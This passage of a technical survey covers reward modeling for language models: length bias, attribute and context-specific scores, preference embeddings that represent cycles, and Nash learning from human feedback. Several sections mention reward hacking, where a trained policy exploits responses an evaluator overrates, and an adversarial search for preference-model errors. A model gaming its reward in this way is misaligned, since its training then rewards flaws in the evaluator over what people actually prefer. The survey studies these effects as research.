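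Attempts to correct for length show how closely the attributes are linked. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that some of the best current reward models overcorrect and penalize long answers. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty on each token. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither of these side effects occurred without the penalty. They argue that reducing the reward for one attribute shifts the pressure to correlated attributes, and that tests on a fixed set of responses cannot detect the shift. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed included the evidence needed to rule it out.

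Such a shift can happen whether or not human preferences fit a single score, so it is not evidence of misfit either. To separate misfit from annotators' preference for length, one could train several reward models on labels from the same annotators while varying the share of trade-off pairs. Long answers would have about the same advantage in every model if annotators simply like length, but the advantage would change with the share of trade-off pairs if misfit is the cause. None of these studies made that comparison, so the link between misfit and excessive length remains a conjecture.

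## Models that use more than one number per item

If human preferences don't fit a single score, a developer can reduce the resulting errors only by dropping the single score somewhere in the model. The model can score each attribute separately, give each response a separate score for each context, add a term for how hard each pair is to compare, or compare two responses directly without scoring either. All of these need extra data, and some versions return to a single score at the last step.

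### Separate scores for each attribute

Annotators can rate responses on several attributes, and a network can learn to predict the ratings. Training a language model requires one reward per response, so most systems combine the ratings into a single score. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes one example, ArmoRM, which has two stages. ArmoRM first learns to predict the attribute ratings. A gating layer, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, then weights and combines them into one score.

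Combining the ratings into a weighted sum brings back every restriction of a single-score model, because the sum is one number per response. In the worked example, even if the network's ratings of A+, A and B matched their marks exactly, fitting the weights to all three pairs would give about 3.26 per point of accuracy and 3.37 per point of clarity. These weights produce the same three scores as before, so each predicted win rate is still off by 15.2 percentage points.

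A model can do better with the same ratings if it keeps them separate until it compares two responses. For example, the formula for normally distributed weights fits all three rates and can use the same parameters for all prompts and responses. Tversky's additive difference model could also use these ratings, and it can also represent the majority cycles that arise when judges compare one attribute at a time.

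The main cost is the ratings. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, note that careful human ratings are hard to collect in large numbers, while ratings by language models are often of low quality. Their method, which they presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, uses ordinary comparisons to make up for scarce ratings. One network reads the prompt and the response, and two small output layers share its internal representation. One layer gives a score and the other gives the attribute ratings. The training loss adds the two tasks together:

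loss = −ln logistic(s_chosen − s_rejected) + squared error of the predicted ratings

The comparisons and the ratings can come from different prompts and responses. After training, the developer can use the score, the average rating, or the average of both.

Joint training improved both the score and the average rating on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 40,000 comparisons, the score's accuracy rose from 64.2 to 71.0, while the best competing method reached 69.5. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the average rating's accuracy rose from 66.0 to 79.9. The gains were uneven, and on the harder chat questions the average rating became less accurate in two of four settings. A 7-billion-parameter version with a gating layer scored 89.0, compared with 88.8 for a 70-billion-parameter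 model trained on the same 20,000 ratings.

Zhang and colleagues also trained language models against these rewards. With an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, the reward often kept rising while a separate gold reward model gave the responses falling scores. With joint training, the gold scores kept rising too. But the gold model also gives each response a single score, so this test cannot detect errors that come from forcing preferences onto one scale.

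The theory has the same limitation. One theorem says that joint training reduces the error of both outputs when data are plentiful, because both datasets help to determine the shared network. The accompanying analysis of choice probabilities assumes that true preferences follow Bradley-Terry. Another theorem gives a lower bound on the average rating:

average rating ≥ c × score − ε

The constant c is positive or zero if ratings and comparisons broadly agree. However, the proof assumes that the network's internal features are bounded, which already guarantees that some ε satisfies the inequality. The bound is informative only if ε is small, and even then a response with a higher score can have a lower average rating. Joint training is a promising way to learn a better single score, but it doesn't let that score fit inconsistent choice rates.

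### Scores for each context or group

Some disagreement has a known source. The best answer to a medical question may depend on whether the reader is a doctor. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, give the reward model such information as part of its input. Each response gets a score for each context z, and Bradley-Terry has to hold only within a context:

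P(A over B in context z) = logistic(s_z(A) − s_z(B))

This can represent people who weight attributes differently if the context identifies them. In the earlier example of two groups that disagreed about item C, separate scores for each group fit all six choice rates perfectly.

The prediction for the whole population depends on how the developer combines the groups. Averaging the groups' choice probabilities reproduces the pooled choice rates, but averaging their scores gives each item a single number again. Pitis and colleagues average the scores when no context is stated, because they consider average value a sensible target for ideal annotation. This target may be right for training a language model, but it does not describe how the population chooses.

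The model also has to infer any context that isn't stated. Pitis and colleagues prove that the error in a score difference is at most the average error within contexts plus a term for misjudging how likely each context is. Suppose A leads B by 2 in one context and trails by 2 in another, and the two are equally likely, so the true overall difference is 0. A model that gets both differences right but gives the first context a probability of 60% will put A ahead by 0.4. More specific contexts make scoring easier but are harder to infer. At the extreme, a context could state which response is better, which would make scoring trivial.

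To test whether models use context, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of more than 20,000 examples in which every preference reverses under another context. For example, an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza may be judged on its use of nutritional and historical facts or on its attention to the economic effect on the food industry. Existing models did better when given the context but sometimes gave it too little weight. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the dataset did better than GPT-4 Turbo and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the context-specific tests. In a separate experiment, 16 to 32 choices were enough to infer a useful user profile. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the dataset from prompts that aimed for clear-cut cases, so the results provide little evidence about how well stated contexts would explain real disagreement.

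Modeling context doesn't help when a judge compares one attribute at a time and has preferences that form a cycle within a single context. It also doesn't help when a person's weights on the attributes change from moment to moment and nobody records why. A mixture of latent orderings, like the one fitted to language models' choices, can substitute for unrecorded contexts, but pairwise data may not determine the mixture uniquely.

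Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed another remedy for hidden context, a reward model that learns a distribution of scores for each response. The spread shows where annotators disagree. But if each response has its own mean and variance and the draws are independent, the model omits the correlation between similar responses. It then cannot describe the worked example once that includes B+, the improved version of B with marks of 2 and 8.5. A ties with B and A+ ties with B+, so each improved response must have the same average lead over both originals. Given that lead, the near-certain choices of A+ over A and B+ over B require the four variances to have a small total, while the near-even choices between A+ and B and between B+ and A require a large one.

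### A difficulty term for each pair

A model can instead keep one score per item and divide each score difference by a measure of how hard the pair is to compare:

P(A over B) = F((s_A − s_B) / d_AB)

Thurstone's full law has this form, so it fits the worked example. Such a model can represent both hard comparisons and the normally distributed weights that make trade-off pairs less predictable. It cannot represent a majority cycle, because dividing the score difference by a positive number never changes which item has the higher score.

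If every pair had its own free divisor, the choice rates would determine only the order of the scores, as with Xing's attention multipliers. Each pair's difficulty therefore has to be determined from other information, such as differences in attributes or the family relationships that Bakshi and colleagues used for Arena models.

*Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback* (Bianconi) describes a model that gives each option a separate score on each of several dimensions. A judge may prefer either option, call them equally good, or call them incomparable. If one option leads on every dimension, the judge will probably prefer it. If each leads by a wide margin on a different dimension, the judge will probably call them incomparable.

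With two attributes, the difference in accuracy can be plotted against the difference in clarity, with a diagonal line where the two differences are equal. Position along the diagonal measures preference, and distance from it measures incomparability. Using the marks as scores, comparing A with B gives a preference of 0 and an incomparability of 8.5, while comparing A+ with A gives 0.35 for both. These measures distinguish an even split from an inability to compare, whereas a forced choice records both as 50%.

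Allowing the answer "incomparable" makes fitting harder. Bianconi proves that no model meeting a natural set of conditions has a convex loss, which would rule out misleading local minima. The answer "incomparable" should be almost certain when the scores conflict strongly in either direction and almost impossible when they are equal. Its loss is therefore low at both ends and infinite in the middle, so it cannot be convex. In the experiments, good optimizers usually found the best fit anyway. The loss of a neural reward model is already not convex in the network's settings, so this may be a smaller drawback for language models than for a table of scores. The experiments used artificial data and a simple grid world, not human judgments.

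Response times could measure difficulty without another question. Psychologists often use the drift-diffusion model, in which a judge accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold in favor of one item. Let v be the average rate of evidence, σ² the variance of its noise, and a the threshold. If the judge chooses the favored item with probability p, then

log-odds = 2av / σ²

average decision time = (a / v) × (2p − 1)

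Choices alone can be used to estimate only the ratio of evidence strength to noise variance, but choices and decision times together can be used to estimate each separately if the threshold is constant. Suppose judges choose the favored item 60% of the time in two pairs, taking one second on average for the first pair and two seconds for the second. The evidence must then be twice as strong in the first pair, and the noise variance twice as high.

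That conclusion depends on the assumption about the threshold. If the noise is constant and people take more care over the slower pair, the evidence in the faster pair is only 1.4 times as strong. The model is also harder to apply to language models' responses, because annotators spend much of their time reading. Longer responses would seem harder to compare even if the choice were easy. The perceptual experiment that Xing analyzed avoided this problem by using bars that people could see at a glance.

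### Judging two responses together

A pairwise preference model takes both responses as input and outputs the probability that people prefer one to the other. It doesn't assign a score to either response, so it can in principle represent any set of choice rates. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the best prediction for a pair is its true choice rate, however often the pair appears. In the worked example, by contrast, the scores changed greatly depending on which pairs the analyst included. With limited data, a preference model can still be badly wrong about pairs unlike those in its training data.

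Ranking 500 responses takes 500 evaluations with a reward model but 124,750 with a pairwise model that compares every pair. The pairwise model's answer may also depend on which response comes first, and its results may not form a ranking.

Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims proposed a cheaper alternative in 2016, the blade-chest model. Duan, Li and colleagues (2017), in *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity*, describe its two versions. Each item has two lists of numbers, a "blade" for attack and a "chest" for defense. In the version that usually predicts better,

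log-odds of A over B = blade_A · chest_B − blade_B · chest_A

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. The other version uses squared distances:

log-odds of A over B = |blade_B − chest_A|² − |blade_A − chest_B|²

Swapping A and B flips the sign in both formulas, so the two probabilities always add up to 100%.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, adapted this idea to language models. A network turns each response into a vector v with an even number of coordinates, called an embedding. The log-odds are

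log-odds of A over B = ⟨R v_A, v_B⟩

where R rotates each successive pair of coordinates by a quarter turn and the angle brackets denote the same kind of product. If the first coordinate in each pair is a blade and the second a chest, this is the first blade-chest formula. The difference is that the network computes the vectors from text, and can therefore handle new responses. It also gives each pair of coordinates a weight that depends on the prompt.

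### How two numbers represent a cycle

With two coordinates, x and y, the formula becomes

log-odds of A over B = x_A y_B − y_A x_B

This equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from A to B. A vector beats any vector less than half a turn ahead of it, so three vectors spaced evenly around a circle form a cycle. The following coordinates reproduce the earlier cycle, in which two-to-one majorities preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

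| Response | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.895 | 0 |
| Y | −0.447 | 0.775 |
| Z | −0.447 | −0.775 |

For X against Y, the log-odds are 0.895 × 0.775 − 0 × (−0.447) = 0.693, which is ln 2 and corresponds to a 66.7% win rate for X. The other two comparisons give the same result because the items in each are also a third of a turn apart.

Bradley-Terry is the special case in which every y coordinate equals 1. The formula then reduces to x_A − x_B, the difference between the two items' scores. All the vectors end on one straight line, which cannot go around the origin, so the preferences cannot form a cycle.

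A model with two coordinates per item also fits the original worked example. One solution is (4.36, 0) for A+, (0, 1) for A and (0, 0.073) for B, which gives log-odds of 4.36 for A+ over A, 0.32 for A+ over B and zero for A over B. The coordinates have no obvious connection to accuracy or clarity, and the perfect fit is not evidence for the model, because two coordinates per item can match any three log-odds. With ten items, there are 45 log-odds to match. Bradley-Terry has nine free numbers, and a two-dimensional embedding has 17 (20 coordinates minus three that only stretch or rotate the whole set of points). Zhang and colleagues prove that enough dimensions can fit any set of log-odds, but a model with that many dimensions has at least as many numbers as there are pairs.

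### Tests of blade-chest and preference embeddings

Duan and colleagues compared blade-chest with Bradley-Terry on five datasets covering sushi preferences, joke ratings, an election and a video game. Blade-chest's accuracy on held-out results was at most 0.09 percentage points higher. Their own generalization of blade-chest gained at most 0.26 points. Both gains were smaller than the variation between test runs.

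Accuracy is an insensitive test because it improves only when a model changes its prediction of the winner. In an example by Duan and colleagues, predicting the wrong winner in two of eight pairs lowers accuracy by only two points. But there is also little evidence of stable cycles in the data. Six of their seven datasets contained cycles of three items, but one of the six, with 100 kinds of sushi, had only about five comparisons per pair, so many of its cycles could have arisen by chance. The dataset without cycles had ten kinds of sushi and more than 2,000 comparisons per pair.

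On RewardBench, the preference embedding raised the average score from 74.9 for Bradley-Terry to 82.3 with the small Gemma model, and from 90.6 to 91.9 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. These are the best results among four embedding sizes, but all four beat Bradley-Terry. On four datasets built from UltraFeedback to contain cycles, like those described earlier, the embedding predicted every preference correctly, while Bradley-Terry got 50 to 63% right.

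Zhang and colleagues got mixed results when they used the embedding to train a language model. GPT-4 Turbo judged whether the trained model's responses were better than reference responses. Training with the embedding gave a higher win rate than training with Bradley-Terry in all 12 settings, by 0.7 to 4.9 points. But the responses were also longer, and after a correction for length, the embedding did worse in 10 of the 12 settings. In the most extreme case, responses averaged 3,249 tokens with the embedding and 1,969 with Bradley-Terry. The higher raw win rates may therefore reflect GPT-4 Turbo's bias toward long answers.

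### Nash learning from human feedback

A pairwise model provides no score to maximize, so Zhang and colleagues train the language model by rewarding each response with its average log-odds against a sample of the language model's own responses. This average is a single number, so it can reintroduce the distortions of single-score models. If the sample consists of A+, A and B, the averages are 1.56 for A+, −0.11 for B and −1.45 for A. B again ranks above A, although the pairwise model correctly predicts a tie between them. However, the averages change as the language model's responses change during training.

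Munos and colleagues chose a goal that avoids scores. A policy, in this context, is a language model's set of probabilities for the responses it might give. Nash learning from human feedback looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

best policy = the π that maximizes the minimum, over all policies π′, of P(π beats π′)

One can think of this as a game between two players who each pick a policy. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing only their own. Since both players have the same options, no policy beats an equilibrium policy more than half the time.

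In the cycle of X, Y and Z, a policy that always answers X loses to Z two thirds of the time. The equilibrium policy gives each response a probability of one third, so every opponent wins exactly half the time against it. In the worked example, the equilibrium policy always answers A+, because A+ beats each of the other responses more than half the time. It never answers B, even though 42.1% of judgments favor B over A+. Nash learning can therefore represent a cycle, but it doesn't guarantee that a minority's favorite ever appears.

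Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium also changes more smoothly as the population changes. In their example, three types of people produce a cycle. If the types make up 30.3%, 34.85% and 34.85% of the population, the equilibrium assigns the three responses probabilities of 34.8%, 34.8% and 30.3%. Maximizing a Bradley-Terry score would always select the first response, but after a small shift in the population it would always select the second.

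The contrast is weaker when training includes the usual penalty for departing from the starting model. The fitted scores in this example are only 0.03, −0.03 and 0. If the three responses start out equally likely and the penalty weight is 1, training with these scores as the reward leaves each with a probability between 32% and 35%. The first response's probability rises to about 79% if the weight is 0.02.

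The two goals can conflict even when Bradley-Terry is exactly right. Suppose one policy's responses always score 0, while another's score 10 with probability 0.4 and −3 with probability 0.6. The second policy has the higher average score, 2.2, but it loses 57% of comparisons. Whether to prefer it depends on whether the size of a win matters, and Nash learning is based only on how often each policy wins.

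Two copies of a policy that train against each other may circle around the equilibrium without settling. Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, an algorithm that instead trains the current policy against a blend of itself and the starting policy. They prove that it converges to the equilibrium of a game that includes the usual penalty, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps. For the proof, they assume that each response's probability can be adjusted separately, which is not true of a real language model.

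Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. The best version beat a model trained with an ordinary reward model in 59.8% of comparisons. Other versions with different blends won between 28.4% and 56.1%, and a version trained purely against itself won 48.9%. They say the experiment was not meant to show that either approach is superior, since they did not tune the methods closely and the reward and preference models may have differed in quality.

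### The case for a single score

A single score combines information from many comparisons. If response A has beaten 20 other responses, a Bradley-Terry model can predict how it would do against a 21st without comparing the two directly. A model that treats every pair separately would have no data for that prediction.

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, October 2026) argues that this makes general preference models easier to exploit. Training a language model against any evaluator tends to find responses that the evaluator overrates, so the evaluator's largest errors matter more than its average error. The paper compares two estimators in the case where one score per response describes preferences exactly and every pair has the same number of labels. One estimator uses only the labels for the pair in question, while the other calculates a score for each response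 from all its comparisons and takes the difference between the two scores.

With 100 labels per pair and ten responses, their formulas guarantee with 95% confidence that the largest error is below 19 percentage points for the pairwise estimator and 10 points for the scores. With 100 responses, the limits are 25 and 4 points. The ratio of the pairwise limit to the score limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of responses, because each score uses more comparisons while each pairwise estimate still uses only its own 100 labels.

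These are upper limits on error, so a larger limit does not prove a larger error. Real preference models also share information across responses because one network processes them all, and a low-dimensional embedding shares even more. The biggest assumption is that a single score fits the preferences. When it doesn't, score-based estimates have an error that no amount of data can remove.

As a rough guide, a pair's observed choice rate should predict better than a single-score model once the rate's standard error is smaller than the model's error. For a pair near an even split, that standard error is 50 points divided by the square root of the number of labels. In the worked example, the single-score model is off by 15.2 points, so the observed rates become more accurate at about 11 labels per pair. In Xing's Arena data, the misfit was around 2 points, so it would take about 625 labels per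 pair, and the average pair had about 200. A single score was therefore the better choice for most pairs there, even though a statistical test rejected it. The correlated Arena model also barely improved predictions of new votes.

Formenti and colleagues tested whether disagreement among preference models reveals errors. They trained five models with the embedding architecture described above, using a language model in place of human judges. The models' average prediction was wrong on 24.3% of new comparisons. The error rate was 40.6% in the tenth of comparisons with the most disagreement and 8.0% in the tenth with the least.

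Formenti and colleagues then trained two language models to play a game. One wrote a response to keep disagreement low, and the other saw it and wrote an alternative to make disagreement high. After training, the share of comparisons that exceeded a disagreement threshold and that the preference models got wrong rose from 4.4% to 9.6%. But the preference models' overall error rate on the generated comparisons fell from 34.3% to 19.4%, so training made errors easier to locate, not more common. Formenti and colleagues did not run the same search against reward models, so the claim that preference models are easier to exploit rests on the calculation alone. Munos and colleagues had suggested the opposite, that training directly on preferences might help to avoid reward hacking, but they did not test this either.

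Formenti and colleagues also ran a small test of Nash learning. A policy trained with Nash-MD won 45.1% of comparisons both against a policy trained in a similar turn-based game and against the one they had trained only to keep disagreement low. All three started from a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and none used a reward model, so the test does not show how Nash learning compares with the standard method.

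### What each model adds

The table compares each model with Bradley-Terry, which has one score per item.

| Model | Added parameters | Failures it can represent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute scores added into one | One score per attribute, plus weights | None | Attribute ratings |
| Attribute scores with varying weights | Variances and covariances of the weights | Violations of strong transitivity; no majority cycles if weights are normal | Ratings on every attribute that matters |
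| Attribute scores with transformed differences | One curve per attribute | Majority cycles from attribute-by-attribute rules | Ratings on every attribute that matters |
| Scores for each context or group | One set of scores per context | Differences between known contexts, including cycles after pooling | Context labels, or errors in guessing them |
| Difficulty term | One per pair, or a few shared ones | Violations of strong transitivity; no majority cycles | A separate measure of difficulty |
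| Blade-chest or preference embedding | At least one more number per item | Any, with enough dimensions | More labels; may give no ranking |
| Pairwise preference model | No fixed number | Any | More labels; one evaluation per pair |
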